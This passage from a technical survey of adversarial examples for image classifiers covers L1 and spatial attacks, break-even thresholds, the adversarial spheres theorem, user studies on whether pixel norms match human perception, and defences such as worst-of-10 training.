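| Gaussian noise on every pixel | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Gaussian noise limited to the 100 directions in which digits vary most | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random shifting of pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The likely reason is a shortcut that Schmidt and colleagues had noticed earlier. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, so a network can remove any change of up to 0.3 by rounding each pixel to the nearer extreme. Once a change exceeds half the brightness range, rounding makes it worse, because it turns a grey speck white.

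Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, had already attacked the same model with changes larger than 0.3. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. Their attack looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

$$c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2,$$

where f falls as the wrong label gains on the right one, up to a chosen margin, and c and β set the weights of the terms. The L1 term favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many, which is the kind of perturbation that an L∞ limit excludes. Sharma and Chen computed the changes on three undefended networks with the same architecture and then tried the altered digits on the defended model.

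When set to a fairly wide margin, the L1-based attack fooled the model on 94.5% of 1,000 digits, with an average L1 change of 34.3. Projected gradient descent, allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.8, fooled it on 99.9%, but with an average L1 change of 270.5. When the attacker needed a particular wrong label, the L1-based attack succeeded up to 98.5% of the time, compared with at most 75.1% for projected gradient descent.

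Sharma and Chen concluded that a change can be large in L∞ and still distort the image very little. Their evidence is weaker than their success rates suggest. The altered digits they showed for the any-error case came from a gentler setting, in which the attack succeeded only 39.9% of the time. At the setting with 94.5% success, the average L2 change was 4.2, more than the 2.83 between the closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's comparison. The distances alone therefore can't show that every altered digit kept its original label.

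They also retrained the defence with larger limits, but training failed at ε = 0.4 and above. Accuracy fell to about 11% even on clean digits, roughly what a model would score by always giving the same answer.

### How often an attacker must be present

In his dissent from the 2018 paper, Goodfellow argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily attackers can find and repeat them. In 2019 he applied this argument to the test set attack. His former co-authors had recommended reducing ordinary errors, but an attacker who can repeat an error needs only one. Goodfellow concluded that any model that stays fixed after deployment is a "sitting duck", and that defenders would need models that keep changing.

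His simplest example was a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to answer when it sees one again. This keeps the error rate under the test set attack at or below r. He called it impractical, since two people may innocently submit the same e-mail to a spam filter. An attacker could also get around it by adding a little noise to each repeated input, or by using a private copy of the model to collect many different errors in advance.

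To choose between fixed models, Goodfellow used the break-even threshold C/(C + D), where C is the clean accuracy that a defence loses and D is the accuracy under attack that it gains. The 7.1% threshold in the 2018 paper came from adversarial logit pairing, a defence tested on ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Logits are a network's raw scores for each class before it converts them to probabilities. The defence adds a penalty during training when an image and its attacked version produce different logits. Under white-box attack with ε = 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training, so D was 27.2 points. A threshold of 7.1% then implies that C was about 2.08 points, since 2.08/(2.08 + 27.2) ≈ 0.071.

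In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow said this threshold assumes that all errors are equally serious and that attackers appear equally often whichever model the operator chooses, although a weaker model may attract more of them. He also warned that a better attack could change the figure. Ordinary training already scored close to zero, so a better attack could hardly lower its score further. It could only shrink D and raise the threshold.

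Four months after the defence was published, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reported a stronger attack in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They ran up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent on the publicly released ImageNet model, compared with at most 10 in Kannan and colleagues' tests, and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. D would then be at most 0.6 points. If the loss of clean accuracy was still 2.08 points, attackers would have to supply at least 78% of all inputs before the defence was worth using.

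Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but replied that their published numbers came from other, unreleased models. The stronger attack was therefore never run on the model behind the 27.9% figure. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested another released model, which Kannan and colleagues had adapted to Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6% when they attacked it with 400 steps and 100 random restarts. The penalty had made the loss surface bumpy, so short searches got stuck.

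Some versions of the defence kept a little of their advantage. When Mosbach and colleagues trained their own Tiny ImageNet models, adding logit pairing to adversarial training raised accuracy under their strongest attack from 16.3% to 16.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%. By the break-even formula, the addition improves overall accuracy only if attackers supply more than about 95% of inputs. The threshold for adversarial training alone is lower, at about 43%. The ordinary model scored 53.0% on clean images and 0.4% under attack, so adversarial training loses 11.8 points of clean accuracy (C) and gains 15.9 points under attack (D). Few operators would expect attackers to supply even 43% of inputs, let alone expect all of those attackers to stay inside the norm ball.

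### Whether test errors imply nearby errors

The break-even calculation treats accuracy on clean inputs and robustness as competing goals. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, instead proposed that ordinary test errors may explain why errors exist close to clean inputs. If so, reducing test error would also improve robustness.

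In "Adversarial Spheres" (2018), Gilmer et al. studied an artificial task in which each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a classifier has to decide which sphere the point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points with n = 500, tested it on 20 million new points and saw no errors. They then searched for errors by moving along the surface of a sphere, which can't change the true label. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

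Their theorem applies to any classifier for this task, however it was trained. If the classifier errs on a fraction μ of the inner sphere (at most half), the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value below which a fraction q of a standard normal distribution lies. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit only to about 0.23.

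This is because in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever pole one chooses. Errors are farthest from other points when they form a cap around a single pole, but even a cap that covers just 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator, so most points are close to its edge.

The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors. Training a simpler network on an unlimited supply of new points produced a perfect solution. With only a million training points, the network's estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, but 325 of the 500 numbers that determine its boundary were outside the range required for a perfect solution. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to build a robust classifier for the same spheres, using a graph that links nearby training points.

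Gilmer, Metz and colleagues themselves showed that the theorem does not carry over to MNIST. Unlike a sphere, the set of digits varies much more in some directions than in others. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so its errors could have been about five times as far away without improving test accuracy. Adversarial training had already increased robustness on real images without reducing test error, which also suggests that robustness can improve without better accuracy.

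Ford and colleagues looked for the link in noisy images instead of clean ones. Suppose a classifier errs on a fraction μ of the copies of an image to which someone has added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ per pixel. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is σ√3072 ≈ 5.54 away from the original, more than 20 times as far. On this account, we should expect a model that sometimes fails in heavy noise to be vulnerable to tiny adversarial perturbations.

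Although neural networks don't have flat boundaries, most of the distances measured on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the formula's predictions. Individual images could differ from those predictions. A model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph as a miniature poodle, and the formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. One attack found a poodle error at 0.189, and another, which accepted any wrong label, found an error at 0.024.

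Ford and colleagues' proof holds for any model but covers only the noisy copies. If μ is below one half, at least half of these copies must lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The clean image sits in the middle of the cloud of noisy copies, and a model could in principle make no errors near the middle but many farther out. The MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues is such a case, since it resists small changes to clean digits but does badly in noise.

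Testing accuracy in Gaussian noise is a simple check on defences, whether or not noise explains adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken, and none improved accuracy in noise. This test could have revealed their weakness without any search for the worst perturbation. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 did improve accuracy in noise, and it raised average accuracy over a range of image corruptions from 76.3% to 80.9%. But it reduced accuracy at the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. Accuracy also fell from 90.4% to 72.7% in fog, which a driver is much more likely to encounter than an attacker with access to the car's network.

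In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) gave a reason to doubt that test errors and adversarial errors are the same thing. They used an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between classes and approximately unlimited training data. The remaining test errors were mostly close to that boundary, on images that people also found harder. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When they allowed only perturbed images that the task itself could have produced, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and those that remained resembled ordinary errors on hard images.

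That differs from the spheres, where the search found errors without leaving the set of valid inputs. But Kindermans and Staats saw a similar reduction when they trained with Gaussian noise, which fits the link that Ford and colleagues proposed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that the sphere theorem probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because real data may have far more structure than points spread evenly over a sphere.

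## How well pixel distances match human perception

Many papers assume that the Lp distance between two images also shows how alike they look to a person. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, separated two claims within this assumption. Let D(x, x′) be the distance between an original image x and an altered image x′. A small distance is necessary for similarity if every image that looks like x is close to it:

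$$x' \text{ looks like } x \;\Rightarrow\; D(x,x') \le \varepsilon.$$

It is sufficient if every image close to x looks like it:

$$D(x,x') \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; x' \text{ looks like } x.$$

If two images can look alike to people despite a large pixel distance, a search inside the norm ball misses some inconspicuous attacks, and a defender who trains only on the ball has no protection against them. Adversarial training also teaches the network to keep the original label for images that no longer fit it, if some changes within the ball alter what people see.

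### Similar images that are far apart

A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has alternating black and white columns. If the stripes shift one pixel to the right and the pattern continues at the left edge, a person sees the same stripes. But every pixel has switched between black and white, so on a scale from 0 to 1, all 1,024 values have changed by 1. The L0 distance between the two images is therefore 1,024, the L∞ distance is 1, and the L2 distance is √1024 = 32. These are the largest possible distances between two greyscale images of this size.

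Slightly rotating or shifting a photograph can produce a large pixel distance. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 photographs, a dog and a horse, that Engstrom and colleagues had rotated and shifted until a network misclassified them. Both animals remained easy to recognise. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. The usual L2 benchmark on CIFAR-10 allows a distance of 0.5. An L∞ limit loose enough to allow these changes would also let an attacker turn any image uniformly grey.

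People who compare two images directly usually miss a one-pixel shift but often notice larger ones. In a user study for *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022), participants judged a pair of images to be the same in 80.7% of responses when one image had moved by one pixel, 56.0% when it had moved by two, and 26.7% when it had moved by five. Hardly anyone would change an image's label because of these larger shifts, even when they are visible.

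### Close images that look different

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, with 399 participants in total, all in the United States. (The abstract gives 299, but the groups add up to 399.) Separate groups labelled different versions of the same images, choosing from ten classes. The studies used labels rather than similarity ratings because images can be similar in many ways. If the groups disagreed about what an image showed, its versions could not be perceptually similar.

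Each study had three groups. One saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and the last saw images designed to mislead people as well as the network. Each participant labelled 25 images, shown at three sizes, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The attacks targeted the adversarially trained models of Mądry and colleagues.

For L0, the researchers used 75 MNIST digits. The ordinary attack came from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) and could change up to 15% of the pixels. It succeeded on 68 digits and changed 4.90% of the pixels on average. For the misleading versions, one researcher edited the digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output. These edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 out of 784.

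The other two studies each used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and needed no hand editing. In the L2 study, every altered image was at a distance of exactly 6 from its original. The ordinary attack started from an image at that distance with a high score on the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of image quality, and the misleading attack started from one with a low score. The L∞ study limited the distance to 0.1. After each step of projected gradient descent, the researchers adjusted the image to raise its SSIM score for the ordinary attack or lower it for the misleading one.

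| Norm | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on ordinary adversarial images | Accuracy on misleading images |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The participants' majority vote was wrong for every hand-edited digit. People were confident about these digits, with an average rating of 4.19 compared with 4.47 for the unaltered ones, so they apparently saw a different digit. Average confidence fell to about 3 for the misleading photographs, and many participants may have been unable to tell what the picture showed.

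The L0 result is the most convincing, since the misleading digits differed from the originals by slightly fewer pixels than the ordinary attack had changed. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* had used human judgements to set a limit of 14.29% of an MNIST digit's pixels, and about 97% of its adversarial digits fell within that limit. But people had judged only the changes that one algorithm made. Someone who chose the pixels to mislead a human reader needed to change less than a third as many as the limit allowed. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) has a more extreme example, in which a one-pixel change of less than 1% in L2 turns a 6 into a 5.

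The limits for the photographs were generous. The L2 limit of 6 is 12 times what the usual benchmark now allows, and the L∞ limit of 0.1 is more than three times the benchmark's 8/255. Sharif and colleagues found no published L2 limit for imperceptible changes, so they chose 6 and took people's 89% accuracy on ordinary attacks as support for it. The L∞ limit came from earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues, and at that limit even the ordinary attack made people significantly less accurate. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that lower limits might exclude all misleading images, but said such limits might also exclude successful attacks.

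They also listed as limitations that they had tested two networks on two collections of thumbnail images, and that labels are only a proxy for similarity. Two pictures can both show a dog and still look obviously different, which would matter to a guard looking for disguises. They did not claim that earlier adversarial examples were visible. They showed that the norm ball contains misleading images, but not that an ordinary attack is likely to produce them.

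*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) provides further evidence that the size of a change doesn't determine its effect on people. People who saw images only briefly made more errors when the images carried an adversarial perturbation. As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation vertically before adding it, which left all its Lp norms unchanged but weakened the effect. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, cautioned that the effects were small, the perturbations were visible, and some later studies had contradicted the results.

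### Structural similarity and combined measures

SSIM looks like a natural replacement for the Lp norms, because its designers wanted a measure that agrees with human judgements of image quality. It compares two images in small windows, using the average brightness μ, the standard deviation σ of the brightness, and the covariance σ_{xx′}, which shows whether the two images get brighter and darker in the same places:

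$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xx'}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_3}.$$

The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ are small and prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

The shifted stripes have an SSIM score close to −1. The two images have almost the same average brightness and contrast, so those two factors stay near 1. But each image is bright where the other is dark, so the structure factor is nearly −1. Sharif and colleagues measured a score of only 0.36 for the rotated horse. Images can therefore look similar without a high SSIM score, just as they can without a small Lp distance.

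*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) found the same weakness in a multi-scale version of SSIM. On a dataset of human judgements about barely noticeable differences, shifting one image in each pair by one pixel lowered the metric's score by almost 12 points, and shifting it by two pixels lowered the score by about 18. The test assumed that these shifts would not have changed people's answers, which the user study of shifts supports better for one pixel than for two.

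A high SSIM score is also not sufficient for two images to look alike to people. Sharif and colleagues found two pictures of different animals that scored 0.89, while a noisy copy of the original animal picture scored 0.77. They also swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig. One edited picture scored 0.95 against its original, while a noisy copy of that original scored 0.87.

Combining several measures doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Requiring two images to pass both an L∞ distance test and an SSIM test can remove some false matches, but it also rejects similar images that fail only one test, so the shifted stripes are still rejected because they fail the L∞ test. Counting images as similar if they pass either test can recover some missed matches, but it also accepts every false match that passes one of the tests. Sharif and colleagues also considered setting a separate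 threshold for each image, which would require either a reliable automatic method or human feedback on every image.

Distances learned by neural networks match human perception better than pixel distances on average. LPIPS, for example, compares the activations that two images produce inside a network. Researchers have since used such distances to train defences. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) measured how often people could see several kinds of attack. The best version of LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with visibility, and even LPIPS with an untrained network did better than L2.

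A high average correlation with human judgments doesn't make a measure safe to use as the limit of an attack, because an attacker can search for the cases in which the measure fails. *E-LPIPS* (2019) reports pairs of images that LPIPS rates as close although people see them as different. It also reports the opposite failure, in which changes inside a small L2 ball left images looking very much like the originals but far from them in LPIPS. In one version of LPIPS, the distance was 1.74 times the average between two images from the dataset, and in another it was 3.12 times the average.

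### When people first notice a change

People can notice a change to a thumbnail well before it is large enough to make them misread the image. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, therefore measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can detect. Of the 32 attack papers they had surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, and about half of those gave no better reason than that other papers did so.

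Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all the attention checks. Participants started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, 299 pixels on each side, and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step. They stopped when the image first looked different, and could go back to check the original. The ten kinds of perturbation included two adversarial ones, as well as changes to scattered pixels, the area around the animal's eyes and the whole image.

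People notice different perturbations of the same photograph at different L1 and L∞ distances, which would not happen if they judged changes by either norm. For a photograph of a panda, the median L1 distance at which people noticed a change was 1,068,581 for the fast gradient sign method, about 120 times the 8,928 for changes to 96 random pixels, measured on a scale from 0 to 255 for each value. For a photograph of a cat, people noticed a change to a small rectangle at an L∞ distance of 35, but a change to a larger rectangle at 12.

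Another comparison tested every value of p above zero at once. If an attacker changes s values by the same amount a, the size of the change is

$$\|\delta\|_p = a\,s^{1/p}.$$

If Lp norms matched human perception, two perturbations that change the same number of values, each by an amount a, would become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either at random places or around the eyes. The median a at which the change became noticeable was 62 for the random places and 37 for the eyes. No Lp norm can account for this difference, because Lp norms ignore where the changed pixels are. Borji later made the same objection in general terms, noting that edges and salient regions matter more to people than other pixels do.

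SSIM, earth mover's distance (the work needed to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's) and the distance between a network's internal representations also failed to match human perception. The 3-norm, which attack papers rarely use, was the closest approximation. A gap between 62 and 37 refutes the hypothesis that people use an exact threshold, but an attacker might accept an error of that size in a rough guide. A 120-fold error, however, makes L1 useless for comparing different kinds of change. The results come from only three photographs, and a real inspector may have no original to compare against.

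*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) studied rankings instead of thresholds. Twenty people saw an original image with up to 20 altered versions and picked the five closest to it. Over ten sets of images, an individual's selection differed from the group average by 0.73 of a choice, while a selection by L1 distance differed by 1.18. L1 distance therefore matched the group less closely than individual people did, but the gap was less than half a choice out of five.

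Salamati and colleagues then left the norm out of the search. Their algorithm generated altered images and discarded any that the network still classified correctly. A person picked the remaining images that looked most like the original, and the algorithm used them to generate the next batch. Some searches took 180 rounds, but others took only three.

### Visibility at the usual limits

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a user study of L∞ limits that researchers commonly use. When 26 volunteers compared photographs of faces side by side, they identified the altered one 35% of the time at a limit of 4/255 and 60.8% at 8/255.

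*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower detection rates for an attack on models that process both images and text. People knew that some images had been altered, but they flagged 27.4% of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. The other study found a detection rate of 60.8% at 8/255, but it used different images, attacks and tasks, so the norm isn't the only possible explanation for the gap.

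A second experiment in the 2026 study held the task constant. Ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a limit of 16/255, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These percentages aren't detection rates, because every image had been altered and the participants, who believed that only half had been, had to choose exactly 20. But the ranking shows that attacks with the same limit can differ greatly in how visible they are.

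*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) proposed judging attacks with no norm limit by human ratings instead of by distance from the original image. People rate how modified an image looks, and an attack counts as imperceptible if its average rating is within 0.2 of the average for real images. With 346 participants and more than 34,000 ratings, none of the six attacks tested met this standard. Measures that compare an altered image with its original did not reliably track the human ratings. GPT-4o consistently flagged images from only four of the six attacks, so Fazlija and colleagues suggested using it just for preliminary screening.

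### Images whose true label changes

For researchers who use the norm ball only to carry a known label over to a new image, the serious problem is an image inside the ball that belongs to another class. The misleading images of Sharif and colleagues had changed both people's answers and the network's. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for images that change people's answers but not the network's. Let O(x) be the label that people give an image and f(x) the model's label. An invariance-based adversarial example x′ satisfies

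$$O(x') \ne O(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') = f(x).$$

This kind of adversarial example exploits a model that ignores relevant changes, whereas an ordinary one exploits sensitivity to irrelevant changes. An extreme case is a classifier that gives every image the same label. No perturbation can change its output, so it is perfectly robust in the usual sense, but it misclassifies every image from any other class. Rounding pixel values on MNIST is a milder case, since it can make a visible 4 identical to a 1.

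To make L0 examples, Jacobsen and colleagues took an MNIST digit and searched the training set for the nearest digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size to align the two. They grouped the pixels that differed substantially into clusters and tried every combination of clusters, since some of the differences were irrelevant. They then used a generative model to pick the version that looked most like a real digit of the new class. The result differed from the original by 25.9 pixels on average. The simpler L∞ method blended the original towards a digit of another class, changing no pixel by more than 0.3.

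Forty people labelled the altered digits. Their most common answer differed from the original label for 55 of 100 L0 images and 21 of 100 L∞ images. An undefended network agreed with people on 54% of those 55 L0 images, while a network defended against L0 changes agreed on only 38%. This supports Jacobsen and colleagues' argument that training a model to ignore small changes can make it worse at noticing changes that alter what people see. The L∞ results don't show this effect because the undefended network disagreed with people on all 21 of those images, so a defended network could not do worse.

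Jacobsen and colleagues also gave an example from ImageNet. An almost imperceptible perturbation of a photograph labelled as a tennis ball had an L2 length of 24.3. Removing the ball, which left a strawberry as the main object, changed the image by only 23.2. A model that gives the same classification for every change up to 24.3 must therefore still classify the image as a tennis ball after the ball is removed. The researchers conceded that the picture is ambiguous because the original contains both objects, but the same conflict can arise wherever an image of another class is closer to the original than a harmless variation is.

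*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a follow-up by Tramèr, Jacobsen and others, shows that finding a distance that avoids this conflict is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Such a distance would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Anyone who had it could classify every image perfectly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving each image the label of the nearest example. The reader on the blog foldl had suspected much the same about defining content-preserving changes.

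The follow-up also tested an MNIST defence that was mathematically guaranteed not to change its answer when an image was altered within a given L∞ limit. An algorithm and a person each altered digits within the limit, trying to change which digit people saw. The model agreed with people on about 60% of the algorithm's images and 12% of the person's, which is about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. Both figures include images that people still read as the original digit. If the model had read the original correctly and was guaranteed to keep that answer, it had to misread any version that had become another digit.

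Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels, which suggests that perturbations can change what people see even at 8/255, a much smaller limit than those used on MNIST. Their images came from an attack on a highly robust network. They cite Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust networks mislead people more than attacks on ordinary ones. An attacker has to change what a robust network relies on, which may be closer to what people rely on.

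*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives examples at the same limit, from attacks on a classifier that combines several resolutions of an image. After one attack, most people saw a picture of a house as a road, and after another, most saw the sea as a mountain. The classifier also answered "road" for the altered house, which robust accuracy counts as an error because the scoring still uses the original label. The paper doesn't report how common such examples are.

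## Rotations, translations and smooth deformations

Tilting or shifting a photograph slightly leaves it looking much the same, but changes its pixel values by far more than the usual norm limits allow. Fawzi and Frossard showed in 2015 that small rotations and shifts could fool networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they compared networks by the smallest transformation that fooled each one. In December 2017, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues measured how much damage an attacker could do with these transformations alone, in a paper first published as *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* and later retitled *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. A month later, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) presented an attack that bends an image instead of moving all of it rigidly, in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*.

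### An attack with three numbers

An attacker rotates an image by an angle θ around its centre, then shifts it by δu pixels horizontally and δv vertically. The pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

For example, rotating an image by 30° and shifting it 3 pixels horizontally moves a pixel from (10, 0) to (8.66 + 3, 5), or (11.66, 5). Most pixels end up between grid positions, so the software blends neighbouring values to fill the new grid. Areas that the original image no longer covers become black.

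The attacker looks for the three numbers that raise the loss most:

$$\max_{\delta u,\,\delta v,\,\theta} L(\theta_{\text{net}},\, T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta),\, y),$$

where T is the transformation and θ_net stands for the network's parameters. Instead of a norm limit, Engstrom and colleagues limited each of the three numbers. They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which meant 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet.

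They searched this space in three ways. Grid search tested all 775 combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles. The worst-of-10 search picked ten combinations at random and kept the one on which the model did worst. Both methods needed only the model's outputs. The third method ran projected gradient descent on the two shifts and the angle for 200 steps from a random start, which required access to the network's internals.

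| Test of the standard models | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search, shifts only | 89.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Grid search, rotations only | 71.0% | 24.7% | 45.0% |
| Full grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

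The full grid search reduced accuracy from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. The reduced accuracies are upper limits on robust accuracy, because an attacker could also use angles and shifts between the grid points. Google Brain's 2018 contest later used a spatial grid attack in its warm-up.

Rotations reduced accuracy more than translations on all three datasets, and combining the two reduced it much more than either alone, especially on MNIST. Even a single random transformation lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 32 points. This is a problem even without an attacker, because objects in photographs are not always upright and centred.

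The amateurs and phishers who attack real systems with simple image edits could make ten random guesses, but the guesses worked better on some images than on others. If each random transformation had independently left a CIFAR-10 image correctly classified 61% of the time, fewer than 1% of the images would have stayed correctly classified through all ten guesses. The actual figure was 20%, and on ImageNet it was 48%. Most images were misclassified at only a few of the 775 grid points, which ten guesses will often miss, while a substantial minority were misclassified at a fifth or more of them.

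A rotation or shift also pushes part of the image out of the frame, which might have caused the errors. To check, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border around each image before transforming it, so that nothing was lost, and trained new models on the bordered images. The grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet.

### Why the gradient search did badly

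On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps were about as effective as one random transformation. This is surprising because gradients work well inside the norm ball, where Mądry and colleagues had found that searches from different starting points ended at similar losses.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual images as the angle and shift changed. The plots had many peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if a much higher one is a few degrees away. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction to follow. The angles that fooled an ImageNet model were also scattered, so the model could misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one and then misclassify it again.

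They thought these peaks were such an obstacle because the search had so few dimensions. A search over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can usually find some direction in which the loss still rises, but a search over only three numbers has few ways around a region of lower loss.

The practical lesson for testers is to try many transformations and not to trust the gradient. On ImageNet, the gradient search alone would have put accuracy under attack at 63%, twice the 31% that the grid search found. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard also used gradients in a 2018 method that measures how far a geometric transformation must go before it fools a network. Engstrom and colleagues doubted that anyone could tell how close this method came to the true worst case. The Kanbak method also measures distance along a curved surface of transformed images, which is harder to interpret than an angle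 and a number of pixels.

### Defences against rotations and shifts

Adversarial training against L∞ perturbations gave little or no protection against rotations and translations. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy under the full grid search from 26.0% to 1.2%. Shifts of up to 3 pixels alone reduced the L∞-trained model's accuracy to 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the standard model. On CIFAR-10, L∞ training raised accuracy under the grid search only from 2.8% to 6.0% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points.

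Engstrom and colleagues then added an L∞ perturbation to images that they had already rotated and shifted. The losses in accuracy from the two attacks roughly added up, so a defender can't treat robustness to one as a substitute for robustness to the other.

The obvious defence is to rotate and shift the training images at random. This worked well on MNIST and fairly well on CIFAR-10, but hardly at all on ImageNet, where it also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 76.0% to 66.0%. Worst-of-10 training, which tries ten random transformations of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss, worked better. It follows the same principle as adversarial training but uses random sampling instead of gradient search, and it takes about six times as long as standard training.

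The other defence needs no retraining. The model classifies several randomly transformed copies of each input, with rotations of up to 15° and shifts of up to 5%, and returns the most common answer. The attacker may have found one of the few angles at which the model fails, but the defender's random rotations move most of the copies away from that angle. By itself, voting helped little on CIFAR-10 and made the standard MNIST model worse. It was more useful on top of worst-of-10 training:

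| Model under full grid search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts in training | 97.0% | 61.7% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.9% | 71.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10 training and voting | 98.5% | 81.5% | 56.5% |

(The defended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models in this table trained on a slightly wider range than the attacker could use, up to 40° and 13% of the image size. The ImageNet models trained on the attacker's own range.)

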